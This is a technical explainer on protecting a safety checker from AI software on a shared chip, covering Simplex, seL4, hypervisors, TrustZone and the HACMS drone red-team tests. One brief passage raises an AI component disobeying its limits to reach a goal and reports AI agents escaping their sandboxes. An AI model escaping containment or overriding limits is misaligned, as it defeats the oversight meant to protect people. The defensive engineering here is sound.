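# TrustZone and TPMs for isolating safety logic from AI software in embedded systems

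## What a safety checker is and what it must be protected from

Robots, vehicles and drones increasingly run a learned model on the same chip as the code that keeps them from hurting people. The model and the software that runs it (together, the AI component) are large, change often and sometimes fail. A safety checker is a small program between the AI component and the motors that allows, alters or blocks each command. The checker is useful only if it keeps working when the AI component fails. A shared chip doesn't guarantee this by default, because both programs may use the same processor cores, memory and operating system. Engineers who want this guarantee can use hardware such as Arm TrustZone, a partition built into many Arm processors, and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and keeps a record of start-up.

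A warehouse robot will serve as an illustration; it is invented, and so are its figures. Its neural-network planner runs on Linux and issues a wheel-speed command 50 times a second, or once every 20 milliseconds. The robot can travel at 2 metres per second and brake at 2 metres per second squared. A second, much shorter program reads the distance *d* to the nearest person from a laser scanner and limits speed near people. It takes *v*, the larger of the robot's present speed and the commanded speed, and passes the command only if

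*vT* + *v*²/2*a* < *d*

where *T* is the 20 milliseconds until the next check and *a* is the braking rate. Otherwise it applies the brakes. At full speed the left side comes to 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04 metres. With a person half a metre away, nothing above about 1.37 metres per second passes. The rule assumes that the person stands still and that the scanner sees them.

### The Simplex architecture

The robot follows a pattern called the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade control and radar systems while they ran, even if the new module contained errors. The standard protection at the time was to run identical copies on several computers and take a majority vote, which did not help with upgrades. A new version on a minority of the computers has no effect, and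 a new version with a bug on the majority brings the system down. Simplex instead pairs components that may give different outputs, as long as each meets the same safety requirements.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts. The high-performance controller, which is the AI component in the warehouse robot, does the job well but has no safety guarantee. The fallback controller is safe but performs poorly. In the robot, it only brakes until the robot reaches its safe state, standing still with the brakes on. The safety checker is the third part, the switching logic. It monitors the machine's state and the proposed actions, switches to the fallback when an action may be unsafe, and switches back once the machine has recovered.

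An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its fallback controller must be able to keep it flying. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

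The high-performance controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers have proved a slow sorting routine correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list, but not add, delete or modify items, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever code the fast routine contains. Control is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a given command is the correct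 one. Sha instead checks only whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command, and allows the command if so. The warehouse checker likewise contains no test of whether the planner's route is sensible.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit now, from recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can keep the system within the limits indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The system must therefore switch to the fallback controller while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how far the state can move before the next check. In the warehouse rule, that margin is the term *vT*.

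Finding the boundary is the difficult part for most machines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of the recoverable region as the constraint on a safe switching rule. A boundary that is too generous triggers the fallback too late, while an overly cautious one means the AI component is rarely in control.

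### Why engineers can verify the checker and not the network

A proof about the checker concerns only the safety limits, the physics of the machine and the fallback controller, while a proof about the planner would have to cover everything the planner does, including finding routes and reading camera images. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the checker's proof gets no harder as the main controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they replace that controller. They acknowledge work on provably safe neural networks, but find that these systems are often too complex and change too much for rigorous guarantees.

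*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) shows how small a checker and its fallback controller can be. In its experiment, a neural network with 769 parameters, tiny by current standards, balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The fallback controller multiplies four measured errors by four fixed numbers. The checker computes **x**ᵀ*P***x**, where **x** holds two angles and two angular velocities and *P* is a fixed four-by-four matrix. It switches to the fallback when the result reaches 1 and back to the network when it falls below 0.1. The computation took at most 0.38 microseconds. The matrix comes from an analysis of the arm and pole under the fallback controller alone, so it doesn't depend on which network is used.

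Even so, "verified" means verified against a model of the machine. Nesti and colleagues varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent, sampled the boundary and found no state that the formula wrongly counted as recoverable. They say this is not an absolute guarantee. They also left out a one-step prediction that a strict proof requires, partly because they lacked computing time.

### Three threats

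The most obvious threat is that the AI component gives wrong outputs. Nesti and colleagues list the usual causes: scenes unlike the training data, small malicious changes to the input, and delays that vary widely because the software and accelerators are designed for good average speed rather than a worst-case limit. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove this threat. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous movement, and that a text filter does not test whether a movement respects physical limits. It also notes that an attacker's laser and an unlucky reflection can cause the same misperception. In either case the software is intact and the checker receives a bad value. Even a checker running as an ordinary Linux program would catch that value, unless a memory error in the AI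 component had corrupted the checker.

AI frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are large, depend on many third-party libraries and run on a full operating system. Nesti and colleagues say the frameworks' developers did not follow security- or safety-related programming practices. An intruder who gains code execution through this software and takes over Linux can stop the checker, change its limits or write to the motor driver directly. Simplex did not originally address such attacks because it was designed to contain mistakes. *S3A* (2012) extended it to handle attackers by having the checker monitor the state of the computer as well as that of the machine. The *S3A* design builds on an earlier Simplex variant that moves the checker and the fallback controller onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer configures, separate from the processor that runs the complex controller.

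Nesti and colleagues drove a small rover down a corridor, with the AI component and the checker in separate virtual machines under a hypervisor, a software layer that divides one computer among several operating systems. In a simulated attack, they doubled the AI component's speed commands. The checker capped the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. But the attack used an ordinary message that the program was designed to accept, and they concede that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The experiment tested how the checker responded to wrong outputs, but did not test whether the hypervisor could withstand an attempt to break it.

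Even without an intruder, the AI component might act against its limits if the speed limit kept it from reaching its goal. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own AI agents had escaped the software sandboxes meant to contain them. These were large models in data centres, not embedded ones.

Only small AI models fit on a robot. According to *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026), boards with gigabytes of memory can run models of one or two billion parameters, while microcontrollers with under 512 kilobytes can run only specialised networks for tasks such as spotting a keyword. A robot may also take orders from a large model over a network. For both onboard and remote models, the paper proposes a hard-coded layer without AI that validates every action. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements.

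An engineer isolating a safety checker faces much the same problem from an intruder as from a disobedient AI component, because in both cases hostile code is already running beside the checker. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described this situation for the US Air Force, whose planners worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts on shared computers. A barrier around the system is useless against someone already inside it, so the defence has to lie in whatever controls how programs run.

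### Four properties

Anderson required the mechanism that checks each access to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Sha, writing about control systems, added timeliness. To meet these demands, a safety checker on a shared chip needs four properties besides smallness.

1. *Its code is unaltered.* The program that runs is the one that the engineers verified. An intruder who replaces the file in the robot's storage and waits for a restart has won without ever touching the running checker.
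2. *Its memory is out of reach.* Neither Linux nor the AI component can write to the checker's data. One changed number is enough: with the braking rate set to 20 instead of 2, the warehouse rule would let the robot come within 14 centimetres of a person at full speed.
3. *Every command passes through it.* If Linux has its own connection to the motor driver, the checker is optional.
4. *It runs in time.* At full speed each missed check costs another 4 centimetres.

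Nesti and colleagues' pendulum shows the last two in practice. Linux had no direct access to any device in the control loop, so the network's output could reach the motor only through the protected side. The checker ran every 2 milliseconds and tested, among other things, whether a fresh command had arrived. The round trip to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest replies took almost the whole 4-millisecond control period. The fallback controller can take over when the AI component is late, but nothing takes over from a late checker unless the designer has provided for that separately.

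### What the protection rests on

Each of the four properties depends on other parts of the system. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it to include hardware, firmware and software. If the warehouse checker runs as a Linux program, its TCB includes the Linux kernel, because the kernel can rewrite any program's memory. A proof about the checker's few lines of code is therefore weak evidence about how the robot will behave.

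Anderson found this fault in a commercial system of his day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system therefore became part of the protection, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse fully. This mistake is still easy to make. Nesti and colleagues ran the checker on a small real-time operating system for the pendulum, but for the rover they used a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux with robotics middleware because they needed device drivers. This added an entire operating system to the TCB, although the checker itself remained simple.

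A smaller TCB still has to be trusted. A start-up program can test the checker's code, and an earlier program can test the start-up program, but nothing tests the first component in the chain. This component is called the root of trust, and its correctness has to be assumed. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary that cites an ISO/IEC standard, says this is because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* page, designers prefer to put the root of trust in hardware because a protection rooted in software is exposed to a flaw in any component below it.

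Designers therefore look for a place on the chip that does not depend on Linux. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or "secure enclave" in the broad sense, is an area of a processor whose code and memory the main operating system cannot read or change. TrustZone lets a designer build a TEE, which isolates the checker's code and data from Linux while both are running. A TPM records which software the device started and can prove to someone else that the record is genuine, but it does not isolate anything on the main processor.

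## Keeping programs apart with processes, microkernels and hypervisors

Every general-purpose operating system separates running programs from one another, and any processor that can run Linux has the hardware for it. The simplest arrangement on the warehouse robot is therefore to run the planner and the safety checker as two processes, which are running programs that each have their own memory.

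### Two processes on one Linux

The separation depends on the memory management unit (MMU), a circuit between the processor core and the memory that translates the addresses programs use into physical ones. When the planner writes to address 20,500, the MMU divides the address by the page size, usually 4,096 bytes, to get page 5 and an offset of 20. It then looks up page 5 in the planner's page table, a list that the operating system keeps for each process, to find which block of physical memory holds that page, for example block 812. The checker may also use address 20,500, but its own table sends page 5 to a different block, for example 2,041. No entry in the planner's table leads to block 2,041, so the planner cannot overwrite the checker's braking rate stored there. Each entry also states whether the process may read, write or execute the page. If a process attempts a forbidden access,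 the MMU interrupts it and the kernel, the core of the operating system, takes over and usually ends the process.

This would be pointless if the planner could edit its own page table. Processors therefore have privilege levels. Ordinary programs run at the lowest level, where the instructions that select a page table do not work, and the tables are in memory that only the kernel can write. A program that needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send a message, makes a system call. It places its request in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction, which raises the privilege level and jumps to a fixed entry point in the kernel that the program cannot choose. The kernel checks the request, grants or refuses it, and lowers the privilege level before the program continues.

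This separation works well for accidents. If a bug in the planner's image library writes past the end of an array, the damage stays in the planner's own pages. If the planner crashes, the checker finds no fresh command at its next check and applies the brakes.

An intruder is harder to stop, because the kernel enforces the protection and may itself have flaws. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. Any one device uses only part of it, but that part, including the device drivers, runs at the privilege level that controls the page tables. An intruder inside the planner's process can try system calls until the kernel mishandles one, then use the flaw to add an entry for block 2,041 to the planner's table. With administrator rights, the intruder doesn't need a flaw, since Linux normally lets an administrator stop any process or change its memory through a debugger.

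Devices can also bypass the page tables. A camera, network card or AI accelerator often uses direct memory access (DMA), writing to memory without going through the core's MMU. The driver tells the device which physical address to use. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of a project on securing military drones, notes that a malicious driver could point a device at the kernel's memory or another program's. An outsider could do the same by attacking a complex device such as a fast network card. A second translation unit between the devices and memory, called an IOMMU or System MMU, addresses this by confining each device to pages listed in a table. On an ordinary system, the Linux kernel fills in that table too.

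### Shrinking the privileged code

A microkernel contains only the code that needs high privilege, mainly for managing threads, page tables, message passing and interrupts. File systems, network software and drivers run as ordinary processes, so a bug in the camera driver does not expose the checker, provided an IOMMU confines the camera's memory access. The microkernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018). A program on seL4 can act on an object only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. Without a capability for the checker's thread, the AI component cannot stop that thread, and it cannot bypass this rule by becoming an administrator.

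AI frameworks are built for a full operating system, which a bare microkernel does not provide. A hypervisor solves this by running a complete Linux as a guest in a virtual machine. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, and on Arm chips it has a higher privilege level than the kernel. The guest Linux still manages page tables for its own processes, but the hardware translates what the guest treats as physical addresses through a second set of tables that only the hypervisor can write. An intruder who takes over the guest's kernel can rewrite the first set but can still reach only the memory that the second set allows.

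seL4 can also serve as a hypervisor. The code that imitates hardware for the guest then runs outside the microkernel as an unprivileged program. If it fails, the guest fails with it, but the other programs keep running.

Klein and colleagues caution that moving an existing system into a virtual machine adds no security by itself. If the planner and the checker move together, they still share one Linux kernel. The engineer has to take the checker out of that Linux and let the two sides exchange only the messages they need. Even then, the TCB includes the hypervisor, the checker's drivers for the scanner and the brakes, the start-up code, the hardware, and the configuration that assigns memory and devices to each side.

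### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot. A flight computer controls the aircraft. A mission computer handles the camera and the link to the ground station, and passes navigation commands to the flight computer. In 2013 a red team, professional penetration testers hired by DARPA, broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

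The original mission software was about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Boeing's engineers first put all of it into one virtual machine on seL4, then split it up. They rewrote the navigation part to run outside Linux, in a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software and the data recorder stayed mostly unchanged, each in its own Linux virtual machine. The old Pentium processor lacked the hardware support that seL4 needed to run virtual machines, so the engineers replaced it with an Intel Core i7.

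They also added a safety checker that enforces a geo-fence, a rectangle that the helicopter must stay inside. The checker rejects any uploaded route that would leave the rectangle. During flight, it compares the helicopter's position and velocity with the boundary and orders the helicopter to circle if a crossing is imminent.

On 9 February 2017 the helicopter flew with this software under two attacks. In the first, the red team built a small computer that posed as a USB keyboard and plugged into the socket normally used by the data recorder's drive. It repeatedly typed a command to stow the camera. According to Rockwell Collins, this attack works on the original aircraft, whose mission software has no internal barriers. On the rebuilt helicopter, the attack could not get out of the data recorder's virtual machine.

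The second attack used a message that the system was meant to accept. In one of its modes, the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is looking at. Altered camera software reported a false point on a mountain just outside the fence. seL4 did not block the message because the camera software was allowed to send coordinates. The geo-fence checker stopped the helicopter from leaving the permitted area, and seL4 isolated the checker from the altered software. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens drones protected by only the HACMS approach or only run-time checking.

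Klein and colleagues say that the red team had all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and administrator rights on the camera's Linux, which simulated a break-in that had already succeeded. The team could not get from there into other components. Because the attack started inside Linux, this is much stronger evidence of isolation than a failed attack from outside would have been. A safety checker running beside a compromised AI component would face the same situation.

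The flight test was more controlled than some accounts suggest. DARPA (2025) says the team repeated its earlier takeover attempt with two test pilots on board, and sees this as a sign of confidence in the software. Rockwell Collins describes two prepared attacks, attributes the altered camera code to Boeing rather than the red team, and notes that the safety pilot could override the computers at any time.

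A quadcopter demonstration in April 2017 compared two versions of the drone's software. In both, attackers entered the camera's Linux virtual machine over Wi-Fi. A flaw in the first version let them search memory outside the virtual machine. They replaced the keys for the radio link, locked out the legitimate ground station and landed the drone in "hostile territory". When they tried the same search on the second version, which used seL4, they found only blank memory. They then crashed the camera's Linux with a program that copies itself without end, but the drone continued to follow commands from its ground station, whose operator restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

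### What the seL4 proof assumes

Researchers used machine-checked proofs to show that seL4's C code behaves only as its specification allows. Further proofs show that no component can gain access or change data beyond what the policy allows. For one Arm architecture, ARMv7, the researchers extended the result to the compiled program, so that it does not rely on the compiler being correct.

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as specified, so they don't cover attacks that exploit a fault in the memory chips. They also don't cover information leaks through timing. In 2017 the researchers had formally described the unit that confines DMA devices but had not included it in the verification. The proof for the program that creates the components and hands out their capabilities after start-up covered a precise model of the program, not its code. The proofs also don't show that the access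 policy is safe, so the kernel would enforce a policy that gives the AI component access to the motors.

Another gap is that the helicopter flew with a close variant of the verified kernel that had not itself been fully verified. Its mission computer used an Intel chip, but Klein and colleagues listed the complete chain of proofs as current only for ARMv7. In September 2017, seven months after the flight, Rockwell Collins stated that the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had open assumptions in its last step, from the design to the C code.

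Designers also need to know how long the kernel can delay a checker. The project calculated a worst case of 1 millisecond on a 572-megahertz ARM11 processor for a system that avoids long kernel operations after start-up. Arm has not published the timing details needed to repeat the calculation for its later cores, so the figure does not apply to them. Contention for caches and memory adds further delay.

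Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins, has completed an initial integration of seL4 into its mission software for air vehicles. Most current deployments of that software run on AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines several Arm cores with configurable circuits.

### A neural network and its checker on one chip

Nesti and colleagues used the same chip family to run a neural network alongside the checker that guards against it. They published the study as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. The hypervisor, CLARE, is a product of the Italian company Accelerat. One of the seven authors works for Accelerat, two others sit on its board, and all three report holding equity or stocks in it. The paper is therefore best read as a demonstration by people with an interest in the product.

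CLARE divides the chip into two virtual machines. The rich domain runs the neural network on ordinary Linux. The safe domain reads the sensors that the control loop depends on, drives the motors, and contains the checker and the fallback controller. A configuration fixed in advance assigns cores, memory and devices to each side. For the pendulum, the rich domain received three cores and 2 gigabytes of memory, and the safe domain received one core and 256 megabytes. The channel between them holds only the newest message, so old commands cannot pile up.

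The pendulum's checker has to recognise the states from which the fallback controller can recover, which control engineers call the controller's region of attraction. Nobody can compute this region exactly for such a machine, so the researchers used an optimisation procedure to find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. The checker's formula reaches 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The threshold for reconnecting the network is much lower, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

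The team trained the network in simulation with random pushes and then ran it on the real pendulum. When they gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The checker switched to the fallback controller, which restored its balance, and the network then took over again. The team shows this recovery in a graph and a video but gives no success rate over repeated trials.

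Over 10,000 measurements, the safe domain's steps (reading the sensors, exchanging messages, computing the formula and choosing a controller) took less than 4 microseconds each. The trip to the neural network and back took far longer and could fill almost the whole control period, even though the network was small. A much larger network would need an accelerator or would have to control a slower machine.

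The rover's checker has no such formula. The wheels slip on the corridor floor, and the researchers set the checker's limits, which they call a safety envelope, by experiment. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, supplies up to 300,000 points every 100 milliseconds. The safe domain discards points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. Far from obstacles, the checker passes the network's commands unchanged. As the distances shrink, it limits the speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. In the innermost zone it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. The checker ignores the camera, which belongs to the rich domain, because lighting and perspective make distances from images less reliable.

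To test the forward limits, the team drove the rover towards a wall with a constant speed command near its maximum of about 3 metres per second, and the rover stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the checker ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. When the simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, the rover began to weave, probably because the network had never trained at such speeds, but the rover didn't need an emergency stop.

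The corridor was only about two metres wide, and cautious side limits would have stopped the rover constantly, so the team made them smaller. They justify this partly by noting that the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. This relies on the AI component, which the safety logic is not supposed to trust, and under attack the output could exceed that speed. The rover didn't hit a wall in the run they report, but the argument for the side limits no longer applied.

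On the rover, messages made the round trip between the two domains in 10 microseconds or less in over 99 per cent of 10,000 trials. This suggests that Linux and the network, not CLARE, caused most of the pendulum's delay, although the two machines used different boards and software. The rover's full cycle met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 measurements.

Nesti and colleagues thus have good evidence that a hypervisor can separate the two sides without slowing the control loop much. Their case for its resistance to attack is only a statement that nobody can interfere with the safe domain, which has no internet connection. CLARE can also watch a virtual machine for abnormal behaviour and replace it with a clean backup, but the experiments did not test this feature. The study also contains no proof of CLARE's isolation comparable to the one for seL4.

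The design also took considerable work, because each sensor needed its own port and the team had to divide the Ethernet and USB connections between the domains. The rover's safe domain, with its Linux and robotics software, took up two of the four cores.

### When a hypervisor is enough

A hypervisor can protect the warehouse checker without TrustZone if the attacker can only run software on the AI component's side. The hypervisor must be small enough to examine thoroughly, and the robot must boot an unaltered copy of it. Only the checker's side may control the motor driver. Any device that Linux could program for DMA must either sit behind an IOMMU or belong to the checker's side. Under these conditions, an attacker who takes over Linux can only send bad commands or send none, and the checker can handle both.

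Many microcontrollers have neither an MMU nor a privilege level for a hypervisor, so they cannot use this method. Some do have a form of TrustZone.

Designers often use both a hypervisor and TrustZone on larger Arm chips. A hypervisor can create several virtual machines of different sizes, which suits a robot with separate software for navigation, cameras and communication. TrustZone adds a secure world that the hypervisor does not control, so cryptographic keys or a last-resort fallback controller placed there can survive a flaw in the hypervisor. The firmware in the secure world usually has more privilege than the hypervisor and can read its memory, so it belongs to the TCB even when designers put none of their own software there.

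## How TrustZone divides one chip into two worlds

Arm added TrustZone to its Cortex-A application processors, the kind that run Linux, in 2004. It later gave the same name to a different design for its Cortex-M microcontrollers. In both designs, a processor core is always in one of two states, called the normal world and the secure world. Linux, any hypervisor beneath it and the AI component run in the normal world, while the secure world holds whatever the designer wants to protect from them. *Demystifying Arm TrustZone* (Pinto and Santos, 2019) describes the two worlds as having unequal access rights. A safety checker in the secure world can read the planner's command from ordinary memory, but the planner cannot write to the checker's memory, even if an intruder controls all of Linux.

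For about ten years, few outsiders could use the secure world. Pinto and Santos report that chip makers often required non-disclosure agreements before explaining it, and that some boards started directly in the normal world, so developers could not put code in the secure one. Documentation has improved since then, but an engineer choosing a board still has to check whether the maker allows developers to use the secure world.

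### One memory access on an application processor

Suppose an intruder has taken over Linux on the warehouse robot and wants to overwrite the checker's braking rate, which is stored in memory block 2,041. The intruder uses the kernel to add an entry for that block to Linux's own page table.

The MMU accepts the entry because each world has its own page tables and Linux can edit the normal world's. The core then looks for the data in its cache. Each cache line has an extra bit that marks which world it belongs to, so the checker's cached copy of the braking rate does not match the request, and the core sends the write out on the bus.

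Besides the address, the bus carries a signal that marks each read or write as secure or non-secure. The hardware derives this signal from the core's non-secure (NS) bit, which records the current world and which only secure software can change. Pinto and Santos call the NS bit the 33rd bit of a 32-bit processor. The signal acts like an extra address bit, so the same address can refer to different locations in the two worlds.

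The TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) sits between the bus and main memory and holds a list of memory regions and the access each world has to them. It refuses non-secure requests for secure regions. Depending on the chip and its settings, the core receives an error or the write has no effect. A similar component, the TrustZone Protection Controller (TZPC), assigns devices to the worlds. If it assigns the motor driver's interface to the secure world, Linux cannot move the wheels directly.

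The TrustZone specification makes both controllers optional. On Arm's Versatile Express board, for example, designers cannot divide main memory between the worlds. Xilinx's Zynq chips have the full set, but one of their timers belongs permanently to the secure world. A chip whose data sheet lists TrustZone as a feature of the core may therefore still be unable to protect a checker.

A device normally belongs to one world at a time, but the planner and the checker both need the laser scanner. Pinto, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Self-secured devices*, review the usual ways to share a device. If the secure side reads the device through a Linux program, it depends on software it cannot trust. If Linux sends requests to the secure side instead, a hostile Linux can flood it with them. The worlds can also take turns, but then the device needs a reset at each handover, and Linux can misconfigure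 the device during its turn. Their solution is a device with a separate set of registers for each world, which they built for a timer and a serial port on a Zynq chip.

The scanner doesn't need special hardware. The secure world can own it and copy each scan into normal memory, where the planner reads it. An intruder can then falsify the planner's copy but not the checker's.

### A call into the secure world

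Software in the secure world usually runs on a trusted operating system, a small kernel that loads programs called trusted applications and gives each its own memory. OP-TEE is a widely used open-source example. If the checker were a trusted application on OP-TEE, the planner could submit a wheel-speed command as follows.

1. The planner calls a library and supplies the checker's identifier, the number of the function it wants and the commanded speed.
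2. The library makes a system call to the OP-TEE driver in the Linux kernel. The driver puts the request in memory that both worlds can use and executes the secure monitor call (SMC) instruction, which ordinary programs may not use.
3. The core enters monitor mode and starts the secure monitor, the small program that handles every world switch. It saves the registers that Linux was using, changes the NS bit and loads the registers of the secure world.
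4. OP-TEE reads the request, checks that the addresses in it refer to shared memory, switches to the checker's page table and starts the function at the lowest secure privilege level.
5. The checker compares the command with the scanner's distance, sets the motor or applies the brakes, and writes its answer to the shared memory.
6. OP-TEE executes another SMC. The monitor saves the secure registers and restores those of Linux, and the driver passes the answer to the planner.

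The address check in step 4 matters because the secure world can write to almost any memory address. If an intruder controlling Linux supplied the address of the checker's braking rate as the place for the answer, and OP-TEE accepted it, the secure world would overwrite the braking rate. Real systems have had flaws of this kind.

This sequence was designed for services such as key storage, and it is a weak way to run a checker because OP-TEE has no scheduler for trusted applications. The checker runs only when a Linux thread calls it, and it uses that thread's processor time. If an interrupt for Linux arrives during the calculation, OP-TEE gives the core back and continues only when Linux resumes the thread. A hostile Linux can therefore stop calling the checker or leave it suspended. With a key store, the result is a missing signature, but on the robot the motor keeps turning at its last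 approved speed while the distance goes unchecked.

### Interrupts that Linux cannot block

The checker therefore needs something other than Linux to start it. A hardware timer that belongs to the secure world can interrupt the core every 20 milliseconds. TrustZone extends the interrupt controller so that secure software can assign each interrupt to a world and give its own interrupts priority.

Older versions of the interrupt controller send the core two signals, FIQ and IRQ. Arm recommends FIQ for the secure world and IRQ for the normal one. If an FIQ arrives while Linux is running, the core moves to the secure world and handles it there, whatever Linux was doing. Newer versions mark each interrupt directly as secure or non-secure.

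Pinto and colleagues use this arrangement in LTZVisor, a small hypervisor that runs in monitor mode. It places a real-time operating system in the secure world and a general-purpose system such as Linux in the normal one. An interrupt for Linux waits while the real-time system is running, the reverse of OP-TEE's behaviour. This priority suits a checker better, but it puts the entire real-time system in the TCB, because that system can access all of Linux's memory and devices.

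### The microcontroller version

A Cortex-M microcontroller has less memory and often has to respond to an interrupt within microseconds, so Arm left out the secure monitor. On these chips, the core is in the secure state when it runs code stored in secure memory and in the non-secure state otherwise.

Two units classify each address. Secure software programs the Security Attribution Unit (SAU), while the chip maker fixes the rules of the optional Implementation Defined Attribution Unit (IDAU). If their classifications differ, the stricter one applies. If the planner writes to an address classified as secure, the core raises a fault and blocks the write before it reaches the bus.

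A legitimate call goes through a third type of memory, called non-secure callable, which holds only entry points. The planner's code branches to one of these addresses as it would to an ordinary function. The first instruction there must be the secure gateway instruction, SG. It switches the core to the secure state, and the next instruction jumps to the checker's function in secure memory. The function ends with a BXNS instruction, which returns to the planner and switches the core back to the non-secure state. A branch from the planner to any other place in secure memory causes a fault.

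The separate memory type prevents unintended entry points into the secure world. Secure memory contains data as well as code, and a number in a lookup table could happen to have the same bits as SG. If SG worked anywhere in secure memory, an intruder could jump to that number and enter there. SG therefore allows entry only inside the callable region, which the designer keeps free of data.

The two states share most of the core's registers, so the checker's function has to clear any secret values from them before it returns. Compilers for these chips add the instructions to do this. Each state has its own stack pointers, and each can have its own memory protection unit (MPU), which sets access permissions for a limited number of address ranges but does not translate addresses.

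Interrupts need more care here than on the larger processors. A non-secure interrupt can suspend secure code. The core saves the secure registers on the secure stack and erases them before the planner's interrupt handler starts, so the handler cannot read them, but it can still delay the checker. Secure software can set a bit called PRIS to lower the priority of all non-secure interrupts. If this bit is not set, a non-secure program that disables its own interrupts can also delay the checker's timer interrupt.

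| | Cortex-A | Cortex-M |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the core's world | The NS bit | The memory that holds the running code |
| What classifies memory | Page tables and a controller in front of memory | SAU and IDAU, with further filters on the bus |
| How normal software enters the secure world | SMC instruction, through one handler | SG instruction, at any of several entry points |
| Software that performs the switch | Secure monitor | None |
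| Registers during a call | The monitor saves and restores them | Mostly shared, and the called function clears them |
| Separation within each world | MMU with page tables | Optional MPU |
| Typical secure software | Trusted operating system with applications | A few functions or a small real-time system |

### Accelerators and DMA engines

Neural accelerators, graphics processors and DMA engines are also bus masters, which means they send their own requests to memory. These requests bypass the processor core's SAU and MMU. If an accelerator's requests were marked secure, an intruder could make it overwrite the checker's braking rate with the network's output.

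Each bus master therefore needs its own security attribute, and something between it and the memory has to check that attribute. Parodi (2023), in *Single MCU Solution for Safety-Related Applications Using TrustZone*, says that every bus master on Renesas's RA4 and RA6 microcontrollers with a Cortex-M33 core has its own security attribute. On other chips, the designer may have to keep two settings consistent. Nordic Semiconductor lists some peripherals whose DMA transfers always share the peripheral's attribute, and others whose transfers can have a different one.

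The attribute must give an accelerator under the AI component's control no more access than the AI component has, because any software that can program an accelerator can use everything the accelerator can reach. STMicroelectronics has built this rule into the hardware of its STM32N6 microcontrollers. *6. Resource isolation framework security controller (RIFSC)*, a chapter of their reference manual, calls the mechanism a secure guard. If non-secure software may configure a device, the guard forces all of that device's memory requests to be non-secure, regardless of the device's own setting.

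### A map for the warehouse robot

The STM32N657 belongs to this family. STMicroelectronics' *STM32N657B0* lists it as an active product with an 800-megahertz Cortex-M55 core, 4.2 megabytes of on-chip memory and a neural accelerator (NPU) that performs 600 billion operations a second. The chip has no MMU and cannot run the robot's Linux planner. The example therefore needs a smaller robot that keeps the same braking rule but uses a network that fits on the chip and a small real-time operating system instead of Linux.

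The internal memories and peripherals each appear at two addresses. According to *3. System security*, another chapter of the manual, the secure world is meant to use addresses whose first hexadecimal digit is odd, and the non-secure world those whose first digit is even. For example, a variable at 0x34080000 also appears at 0x24080000. External memory starts at 0x60000000 and has only one set of addresses. The division below is invented, but it uses the manual's components and rules.

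| Part of the robot | Resource on the chip | Addresses | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's code, data and limits | Most of SRAM1 | 0x3… | Secure |
| Entry points to the checker | A small part of SRAM1 | 0x3… | Non-secure callable |
| Planner and the latest speed command | SRAM2 | 0x2… | Non-secure |
| Network's intermediate results | NPU memory | 0x2… | Non-secure |
| Network's weights | External flash | From 0x6… | Non-secure |
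| NPU and camera interface | Their control registers | 0x4… | Non-secure |
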